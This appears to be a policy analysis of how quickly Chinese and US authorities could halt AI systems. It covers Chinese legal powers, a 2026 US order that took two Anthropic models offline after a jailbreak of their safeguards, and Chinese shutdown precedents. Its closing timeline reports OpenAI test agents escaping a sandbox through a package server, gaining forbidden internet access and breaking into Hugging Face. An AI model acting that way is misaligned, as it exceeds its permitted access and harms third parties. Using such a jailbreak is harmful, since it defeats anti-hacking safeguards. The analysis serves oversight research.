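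A Chinese official may not need to issue a formal order. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, provincial or central authorities can summon the head of a network operator for an "interview" when they find a significant security risk. The company must then make the changes the authorities require. An official could presumably start with a phone call, and a company that expects to need that official's approval for its next product would have a strong reason to cooperate.

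Orders can also come through the Party. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, so the same officials can act as a state regulator or as a Party body. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the law's passage, lists the Party office as one of the two principal drafters of the recent amendments. An instruction from the commission could reach several ministries at once, and outsiders might never see it.

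The Party also chooses the top executives of the state telecom operators. In 2004 the authorities rotated the heads of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom among the three competing companies. An executive whose next job depends on the Party is unlikely to question an emergency instruction for long. Alibaba and Tencent have Party committees too, but they choose their own chief executives, so the Party has less direct control over them. It can still pressure them through licenses, investigations and access to government business.

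None of this shows how fast an instruction would take effect. Informal channels leave few public records, and a data-center manager may still wait for a written order.

### Why a court would probably not intervene

Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a government order normally stays in force while a company challenges it. A judge may suspend the order if enforcing it would cause irreparable loss and suspending it would not harm the national or public interest. A developer that still had its checkpoint would struggle to prove irreparable loss. It would also have to persuade the judge that it was safe to restart a system the government had just called dangerous.

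The company might also wait up to seven days for a court to decide whether to accept its case. Courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defense or foreign affairs, so the company probably could not challenge a mobilization order there. Under the Data Security Law, the government's decision in a national security review of data processing is final.

Under Article 13 of the Emergency Response Law, the rules on suspending deadlines and proceedings apply if emergency measures prevent a lawsuit or an administrative appeal from going ahead normally. This can delay a challenge, but it does not prohibit lawsuits, and it protects a company that misses a deadline because of the emergency.

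Politics matters more than any of these rules. Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, and Party committees coordinate them with prosecutors and the police. A judge who blocked an emergency order from Beijing would be defying the Party, which oversees judges' careers. A company might eventually win compensation for an unlawful order, but a judge is unlikely to block the order in time to keep a training run going.

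### Do broad powers make for a fast stop?

These powers should save a lot of time once officials have decided to act. They can choose from several laws that cover the owner, the operator and the developer, and they have little reason to fear a court. But they first have to find out which system is causing the harm and decide that stopping it is worth the damage that shutting it down would cause.

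That decision could take longer because so many agencies could claim a role. The Cyberspace Administration would lead on a public chatbot, the industry ministry licenses data centers and supervises telecom networks, and the police investigate hacking. If the emergency spread to power stations or hospitals, their regulators would also want a say. Even the rules Wu cites on recommendation algorithms, a much narrower subject, came from four central agencies. One agency might treat a harmful model as a software fault and another might treat it as a crime, which would affect the powers they used.

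Officials also have personal reasons to consult their superiors first. Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law allows disciplinary action against those who report late, respond slowly, disobey a higher government's command or handle an emergency so poorly that serious consequences follow. According to Wei's comparison, the 2023 draft would have punished unlawful measures that harmed people's personal rights in general, while the final version mentions only their lives and health. A mayor who wrongly closed a data center for a day would therefore probably face less legal risk than one who hesitated while people died, but asking Beijing first would be safer still for the mayor's career.

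Cities could also hesitate for financial reasons. A city that owns the data center loses income when the machines stop. The law also calls for local governments to draw up plans for aid and compensation after an emergency, so the city might have to help compensate the data center's customers. Wu argues that technology companies in both countries use local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. A large employer could ask the mayor to wait for better evidence, or to shut down a competitor's site first. These pressures would matter most in the early hours, before Beijing had taken charge.

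After that, a shutdown could move quickly, because the State Council can set up a single national emergency command whose orders have the same legal force as the State Council's own. Ministries that had been arguing about jurisdiction would then answer to one body. Party discipline would reinforce the order, and the three telecom operators could carry it out in every province.

Wuhan's closure in January 2020 was slow to be ordered but quick to take effect. The city publicly reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, but the authorities did not decide to close the city until January 23, more than three weeks later. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said on state television that, as a local official, he could release information only after he had authorization. The authorities announced the closure at about 2 a.m., and public transport out of the city of about 11 million people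 stopped eight hours later, at 10 a.m.

In an AI emergency, a company might recognize its own model's activity within minutes, whereas doctors in Wuhan needed time to learn how the virus spread. Finding one customer's job among thousands also takes more technical knowledge than closing stations. Still, Wuhan is a reason to doubt that a government able to carry out an order within hours will decide to give it that quickly. The revised Emergency Response Law forbids officials to delay reports or tell others to delay them, but officials who fear bringing bad news may still wait.

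### Three differences from American law

Chinese officials have much broader powers. They can close a site because it is dangerous, without showing that a foreigner is involved or that there is an electricity shortage. Their emergency and network laws also cover training runs and companies that only supply machines, both of which H.R. 9917 would mostly leave out.

China's advantage is less obvious on the question of who decides. Its laws assign responsibility to levels of government and groups of agencies, and who is in charge can depend on the type of emergency and whether it crosses a provincial border. In the United States, the Commerce Department can act alone when export law applies, and H.R. 9917 would put one cabinet secretary in charge. If an AI accident fell outside both, American officials would first have to work out whether any of them could give the order. China has the advantage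 once a dispute reaches the top, because Xi can settle it for both the Party and the government.

The two countries differ most in their courts. An American judge could suspend a shutdown order within hours if a company had a strong claim. A Chinese judge can legally suspend one in some cases, but almost certainly would not do so against Beijing during an emergency. An American official would therefore want time to build a case that could survive in court, while a Chinese official could give the order first and do most of the paperwork later.

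## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government got two AI models taken offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By about 10 p.m., none of its customers could use either model, although the directive barred only foreigners. National Law Review describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

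Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work.

### From a phone call to a letter

The complaint came from Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic and one of its largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials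 that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning.

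The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. with the models still running, and the letter arrived nearly three hours later. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, attributes the deadline to the letter. The earlier reports attribute it to the phone call, which fits better with Anthropic's account that the written order took effect immediately.

Officials went from complaint to order in about a day partly because few people had to agree. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that the president approved of acting. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

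By that Friday, officials already had a grievance against Anthropic and had considered using export controls against it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off that customer, a telecom company, without needing a threat.

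### When access ended

Several status notices from that night survive on websites that track outages. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies the notice for Anthropic's own services, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) copies one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company that forwards its customers' requests to AI models.

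| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to the company's side | Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | IsDown |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
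| Saturday, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | Pingoru |

The AWS time assumes that IsDown used Universal Time, as it did for the Anthropic notice.

Access therefore probably ended between 8:50 and 10 p.m., about three and a half to four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The exact minute is uncertain because a company can post a notice shortly before or after access ends, and different services may have stopped at different times. The AWS notice shows when customers learned of Anthropic's request but not when AWS finished carrying it out.

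Other resellers left even less precise records. GitHub (2026), which offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant, dated its suspension June 12 but gave no hour. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform later restored access, but no public record appears to show what time they withdrew it. Netlify's status page could also mislead readers, because it marked the incident "resolved" on June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back.

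Turning off the models may have taken much less than the full four hours. Anthropic's executives were still talking to officials after they learned that controls were coming, and the company also had to interpret the letter and contact its cloud partners. The four hours are therefore a better measure of how long the company needed to comply than of how long its engineers needed to stop a model. More than four hours had already passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, while the demand was still informal.

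### Why Americans lost access too

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reposted as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited rules on civilian technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why they applied to these models.

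Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Checking each account holder would not have been enough, because requests also come through other companies' software. An analyst in Mumbai or a British employee in New York might send questions through an American bank's account.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to bar them from using the models at work, which an ordinary withdrawal from sale would not have required. That alone did not force Anthropic to cut off American customers, but it made running a service just for them harder.

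Mythos 5 had few customers, and Anthropic knew which organizations they were, but an American company with foreign engineers still could not continue using the model as before. When Commerce partly relaxed the order two weeks later, it exempted listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

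The shutdown was therefore worldwide partly because Anthropic's service lacked nationality checks. If companies have added such checks since June to protect themselves from another sudden order, the same letter would now cut off fewer users.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's worry began with Anthropic's own repeated statements that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Selling Fable 5 to the public was therefore safe only if its safeguards held, and a company that both the government and Anthropic trusted had now found a way around them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026) relays Sacks's account in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, along with a report that officials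 suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

Another official gave a more practical reason for acting quickly. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

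Anthropic acknowledged the bypass but thought it was trivial. It said that officials gave only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Another said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

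Anthropic later reported that in its own tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

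If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline denied hackers very little. But the tests don't fully resolve the government's concern. Officials also had to consider whether a variation on the technique might unlock more of the underlying model, and on Friday they had known about the technique for only a day. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats safeguards broadly. Its evidence that this one was minor looks stronger than anything officials have made public, but most of that evidence came after the order.

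Politics may also have affected the speed. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about military uses of its models. A White House official told Axios that the order was unrelated to that conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about security. If it targeted Anthropic, officials might be slower to act against a company they liked.

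### The talks and the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

Talks continued daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

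Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and officials evidently accepted that imperfect protection. Anthropic says it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes it. Anthropic also announced that it would:

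- let the government test powerful models and their safeguards before release
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks
- provide staff and computing for joint security research
- help write a voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic presents these commitments as its own, so it is unclear which ones the government insisted on. But they suggest that keeping the models offline gave officials leverage they had lacked during that Friday's phone call.

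Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft got it back soon afterward. It also reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before.

### One letter, two models

Judging by ownership records, officials would have needed to call four companies to stop an Anthropic model, even with Anthropic's cooperation, but in practice one call was enough. Anthropic passed the instruction on to AWS, and companies further down the chain, such as Netlify, lost the model whether or not they did anything. Officials did not need a new law or control of any data center, and private ownership of the machines did not prevent the shutdown.

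The order also had effects well beyond the United States. AWS withdrew the models in every region where it offered them, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5. A single letter from the US government could end public access to a model in most of the world overnight if the developer has not published the model's weights.

But the shutdown meant only that Anthropic stopped answering customers' requests on two models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the chips that had been running Fable 5 were presumably free for other work. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 that evening, possibly because Fable 5's users had switched to it, though Opus 4.8 had also had problems earlier in the week.

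No public account mentions a halted training run. The letter that Bloomberg published restricts supply to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using and even training the models. The company also kept the weights, so it could put Fable 5 back on sale the day after the controls ended.

Anyone with an account could easily check that the models were no longer available to customers by sending a request and seeing it fail. That test could not show whether Anthropic was still running the models internally or whether someone else had a copy. None of the published accounts describes an inspection.

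Officials also didn't need to do the kind of tracing that took four days after the Hugging Face breach, because Amazon told them at the outset which model it was worried about. No one has confirmed that an attack was under way in June, so the day between Jassy's call and the shutdown is a poor guide to how long officials would need to stop damage from an unknown source.

### If Anthropic had refused

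By the government's account, Anthropic refused for most of Friday, despite hours of requests and a 90-minute deadline, and acted only after receiving a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. A formal order can evidently work when pressure from senior officials does not, even on a company that publicly supports giving the government power to block unsafe models.

If Anthropic had ignored the letter as well, its lawyers could have argued that answering a foreigner's prompt exports nothing. The law on that question is unsettled, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic could have asked a judge to suspend the letter and kept the models running in the meantime, but its executives would have risked prosecution if the company lost.

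Anthropic could have resisted less dramatically by obeying the order as narrowly as possible. It could have asked users to declare that they were American and kept serving those who did. Officials would then have had to show that a declaration alone was inadequate, while a model they considered dangerous stayed available to anyone willing to lie.

The government would probably have written next to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have large businesses to protect and might well have dropped the models from their own platforms within hours. Closing Anthropic's own service without its help would have been harder. Officials would have had to go to all six of its computing suppliers, and an export order would not clearly have required those suppliers to stop work that served only Americans. A complete shutdown would probably have taken days, because officials would have needed a court order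 against Anthropic or a different legal power.

Anthropic also had unusually good reasons to give in. It had filed to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion, and it could keep selling its other models while it negotiated. It would have had much more reason to fight an order covering everything it sold.

### Several developers at once

Sending the same letter to five developers would take little longer than sending it to one, but would be harder to justify. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but officials acted only against Anthropic's. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. To act against the other developers too, officials would have needed separate evidence about each company, or a danger that clearly applied to all of them.

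Adding companies also makes it more likely that at least one will hold out. If each of five developers had a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of obeying the same evening, and each decided independently, the chance that all five would obey would be 59 percent. Real companies would watch one another, so a developer might hold out if a rival did, or give in more readily if everyone had to stop.

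The Anthropic case may have made other companies more cautious. Semafor reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5. One person familiar with the June directive told Axios that it amounted to a licensing system and that companies would not defy the White House afterward.

In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model within minutes. An order that took every leading model offline would leave the hospitals and banks that rely on them without a comparable replacement. If word of the order leaked, they would ask for exemptions before officials issued it, and each request would be a reason to delay.

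## Case reports: computing and AI services stopped in China

China's 2021 crackdown on Bitcoin mining is the closest case of a government shutting down large amounts of scattered computing. Private companies owned the machines, which were spread over several provinces, and nearly all the machines seemed to stop within about five weeks. Chinese companies have switched off parts of their chatbots, at least partly because of official pressure. In 2009, the government cut most of one region's internet connections for ten months.

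### Closing the Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. Many miners had settled in China for the cheap electricity, and in 2020 they used about 86 terawatt-hours there, an average of almost 10 gigawatts, according to Rystad Energy figures in Fortune (2021).

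China's share of the world's bitcoin hash rate was already falling before the crackdown, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place.

On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee on financial stability promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. That month the State Council also began ordering provinces to prepare to end mining altogether, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, had already announced around the beginning of March that it would close its mines by the end of April.

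Other provinces gave much less notice. On June 9, Qinghai told its mines to close, and a prefecture in Xinjiang reportedly gave mines in one development zone until 2 p.m. that day. On June 18, Sichuan gave electricity companies two days to find and cut off mines, and listed 26 suspected sites. The central government did not publish a blanket ban until September (Forkast, 2022), after most of the computing had stopped.

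The state could close mines it did not own by cutting off their electricity, because state-owned companies control most of the supply. The world's hash rate was lowest on June 27, 37 days after the committee's announcement. Officials could close a single site within hours or days, so provinces probably spent most of those five weeks making their own decisions and finding the mines.

### What the Cambridge figures measure

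The world's total hash rate, the number of guesses miners make per second, is the more reliable of researchers' two measures of how much mining stopped, because miners who hide can distort only the other one. Anyone can estimate it from the difficulty of the puzzle and how often miners solve it, both of which are public. The estimate for a single day depends partly on luck, so the fall of 38 percent over the month is more informative than the low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, points out that this fall roughly matches China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time.

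The other measurement is of miners' locations. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the winnings. Four pools told the Cambridge researchers where their members' connections came from. By this measure, China's share fell from 44 percent in May to 34 percent in June and zero in July, according to The Cryptonomist. It was still zero in August, but in September the pools reported 30.47 EH/s from China, or 22 percent of the world total.

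The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges that hidden mines on that scale would have been hard to build in a month. According to the report, many Chinese miners had kept working but had routed their connections through other countries. As they grew more confident, they switched to relays inside China, which are closer and so cost them less income.

The reported locations can be misleading. Ireland and Germany together had 9 percent of the reported hash rate in August, or about 11 EH/s, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Even if all of that came from China, it would account for only about a third of the hash rate reported for China in September.

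The two measurements are also hard to reconcile. If most Chinese machines had kept running in secret, the world's hash rate would not have fallen by nearly all of China's share. Many miners may instead have shut down in June, waited, and restarted at home over the summer. The world's hash rate recovered by 20 percent in July and August. Rauchs attributed the recovery to machines that miners had moved abroad, but some of those machines may never have left China.

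The Cambridge percentages imply that China had about 79 EH/s in January 2021 and about 40 EH/s in January 2022, so about half of the mining had resumed or never stopped within seven months of the strictest orders. The researchers say the remaining miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

### How far a mine resembles an AI data center

Cryptocurrency mines and AI data centers are both buildings full of specialized chips, and both tend to be built where electricity is cheap. Mining probably used more power. If Chinese companies' AI chips used as much power as CoreWeave's, all those they owned at the end of 2025 would have needed a little over 1 gigawatt. The true figure is higher, because Chinese-made chips are less efficient and the estimate leaves out smuggled chips, but it is unlikely to have been close to 10 gigawatts.

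Cutting the power to a cryptocurrency mine does little harm to anyone except its owner, who loses only income because each guess the computers make is independent of the others. No hospital or bank depends on the results. Officials also wanted to get rid of mining, whereas they want AI to grow. A governor who was happy to cut off miners to meet an energy target might hesitate to cut off a data center that the province had just subsidized.

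A big training run would be much harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine, though. Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so their owners could spread them among sheds and small power stations. A developer who split a 10,000-chip training run among fifty secret sites would need very fast lines between them so the chips could exchange results, and a telecom company would probably notice.

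Inference is more like mining than training is, because one copy of a model can run on a few machines. The crackdown therefore suggests that China could stop its largest training runs fairly thoroughly by cutting power, but that determined people could keep a model running on a small scale.

### Chatbots during the university entrance exams

About 13.4 million students took China's university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, in June 2025. A chatbot can answer an exam question from a photograph in seconds. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but would not answer questions about a test paper.

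*China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had the strictest limits but still gave fairly good answers when users phrased their requests more generally. Foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude had no such restrictions, although people in China generally need a VPN to use them.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from NTU in Singapore, says that the companies acted voluntarily. Zhang describes a mixture of compliance and self-censorship. A week before the exams, three central agencies had announced a campaign against exam fraud, aimed at fake study materials and products that claimed to predict the questions with AI. In announcing it, the agencies did not publicly tell chatbot companies to switch anything off.

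The best evidence of official involvement came a year later, when China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported that the platforms had restricted exam functions in 2025 to meet regulators' demands, according to SBS's *중국 AI 기업들, 대입 시험 '가오카오' 기간 문제풀이 기능 통제* (2026). CCTV also said the 2026 limits would be stricter. The education ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry had met in April 2026 to plan exam security and promised to act against high-tech cheating.

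Companies seem to have expected the restrictions before receiving formal notice. In late May 2026, Doubao's customer service said it would disable answers to photographed questions but had not yet received a notice, according to Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI高考期间 或禁用「拍题答疑」功能* (2026). Baidu had not received one either, and an employee of iFlytek, another AI company, thought every large model would probably have some limits.

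The restrictions returned. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (Wu and Huo, 2026) describes how reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper at 8:30 a.m. on June 7. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed and would reopen after each exam. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the picture as unacceptable. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused too. According to UDN's *大陸高考6月7、8日舉行 多家AI平台涉及考試功能將「限時上鎖」* (2026), the platforms had said beforehand that the limits would not affect ordinary conversation.

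Officials therefore probably demanded a result and let each company decide how to achieve it. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！*, call the 2026 limits an industry consensus, but companies might also all agree to comply with an official request because none of them wanted to refuse it. No public order that would settle the matter has come to light.

Rival companies disabled similar functions at the same hours and could restore them between exams, which is encouraging for an emergency shutdown. But they had known the dates long in advance, and they only had to filter certain requests while their models kept running.

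### Humanlike agents and the rules of July 15

In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew a feature that let people create AI characters with their own personalities and ways of speaking. Users had made tutors, assistants and companions. The withdrawal coincided with new rules on humanlike AI services.

The companies had months of warning. The Cyberspace Administration asked for comments on a draft from December 27, 2025 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). It released the final rules on April 10 (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026), 96 days before they took effect on July 15.

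Users had much less time. Doubao and Qwen notified them on July 4, 11 days before the deadline, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* dates the notices June 3, which is probably an error for July 3, since the article was published on July 6.

*Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that Qwen planned to close its humanlike agents on July 10 and its other custom agents on July 15. Doubao planned to disable its agents on July 15 but let users read their old conversations until October 15, after which the data would be unrecoverable. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from Yuanbao in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026).

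The rules did not require companies to close these services. They called for safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They also excluded services without continuing emotional interaction, so they might not have covered a custom tutor.

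ByteDance and Alibaba said they were uncertain about the rules, according to Yicai, and they removed the whole feature. Anthropic had done something similar in June, when it cut off Americans because it could not separate them from foreigners. But Anthropic had a few hours to comply, while the Chinese companies had three months. ByteDance and Alibaba may have decided that checking millions of characters would cost more than the feature was worth.

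Many users were unhappy. Fortune (2026) quotes one who compared losing her AI companion to being forced apart by her parents. Users could presumably still ask the ordinary chatbot to play a similar character, since the models behind it had not changed, but the companies might block such requests.

### Cutting off Xinjiang

The Xinjiang case was a real emergency order. After deadly riots began in the regional capital, Urumqi, on July 5, 2009, internet providers stopped working from midnight on July 6, according to Global Voices' *China* (2010). On July 7, the city's Party secretary said the authorities had cut access to "quench the riot quickly", according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (2010). Deciding on the shutdown and carrying it out therefore took about a day.

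The cut-off affected a region with more than 20 million people and a sixth of China's land, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in A Virtual Cage*. The authorities also blocked text messages and international calls, and they did not fully restore the internet until May 14, 2010. Some residents rode a train for 13 hours to reach an internet cafe in the next province, according to the Jamaica Observer's *What Internet?* (2010).

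Websites hosted in Xinjiang stayed available to people there, so a similar order today would not protect Xinjiang's hospitals from an AI agent running on machines in the region.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Notice | Speed | Completeness | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Private mines in several provinces | From a few hours to about two months | About five weeks from the central announcement to the low point | Reported activity fell to zero, then recovered to half the level of a year earlier | Hidden locations, small sites, power from outside the grid |
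| Entrance exams, 2025 and 2026 | Answers to exam questions, especially from photographs | Exam dates known long in advance | On at set hours, off again between exams | Main chatbots complied, with some gaps | More general prompts, foreign models |
| Humanlike agents, 2026 | Custom characters on Doubao and Qwen | 96 days for companies, about 10 for users | On announced dates | Whole feature removed, models unaffected | Possibly role-play in ordinary chat |
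| Xinjiang, 2009–2010 | The region's outside connections | None | About a day | Most outside sites blocked, local sites still working | Travel to another province |

The Xinjiang case best supports the idea that central ownership helps China shut systems down faster. State-owned telecom companies ran the main lines, so officials could cut off the whole region through a few organizations. Officials also decided much faster than they did when closing Wuhan in 2020, because they had long treated unrest in Xinjiang as a threat to the state and the riot was obvious immediately. They might act as quickly against an AI attack that looked like sabotage, but more slowly if a model was behaving strangely for reasons nobody understood.

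State ownership explains less about the mining case. Private companies owned the mines, and the order had to pass through provinces with different deadlines and different reasons to cooperate. An order to halt all advanced AI computing would face a similar problem, although there are fewer large sites and officials know more about where they are.

The chatbot cases offer little evidence about how fast a shutdown could happen in an emergency, because the companies had time to prepare. They suggest that private Chinese developers will give up a function when regulators want them to, even without a published direct order. The American government needed a formal letter to get Anthropic to comply, but it was asking for much more and wanted it done the same day.

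### Has China stopped a leading model or a training run?

None of these cases involved stopping a frontier training run or withdrawing a leading AI model nationwide. It is unclear whether Chinese officials have ever ordered either. Finding out would require searching Chinese outage reports, regulators' notices, company filings and leaked instructions, and even if the search found nothing, officials might still have given such an order.

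Finding no reports of a public model being shut down would be fairly good evidence that none had been. Millions of people use Doubao or DeepSeek, and they would notice within minutes if either went offline. The company could still hide the reason by blaming maintenance or a technical fault, especially if the outage lasted only a few hours.

It would be much weaker evidence about training runs, which have no users. An official could end one with a phone call, and the only outward sign might be a new model that came out late or not at all. Developers delay models for many other reasons, such as poor test results or a shortage of chips.

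The American order became public the same evening because Anthropic announced it, and journalists later obtained the letter. A Chinese developer that needs regulators' approval for its next product would have little reason to publicize an order to stop, and might break the law by doing so if the order was a state secret. So outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese officials have any experience stopping a frontier model.

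## Incident timelines and exercises: the delay before an order is given

Before officials can order a model stopped, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to that model and decide that the harm justifies stopping it. In the Anthropic case this took about a day, because Amazon named the model at the start. In two other 2026 incidents, OpenAI took much longer to discover what its agents had done, nine days in one and about two months in the other.

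### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment without direct internet access, but the agents got out by using flaws in a server that supplied software packages. Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
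|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | 55 |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents misusing the package server; the test continues | 23 |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of the server, and take it offline | 15 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | 12 |
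| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
| July 13 | The intrusion ends | 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing its source | 4 |
| July 19 | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | 1 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 0 |

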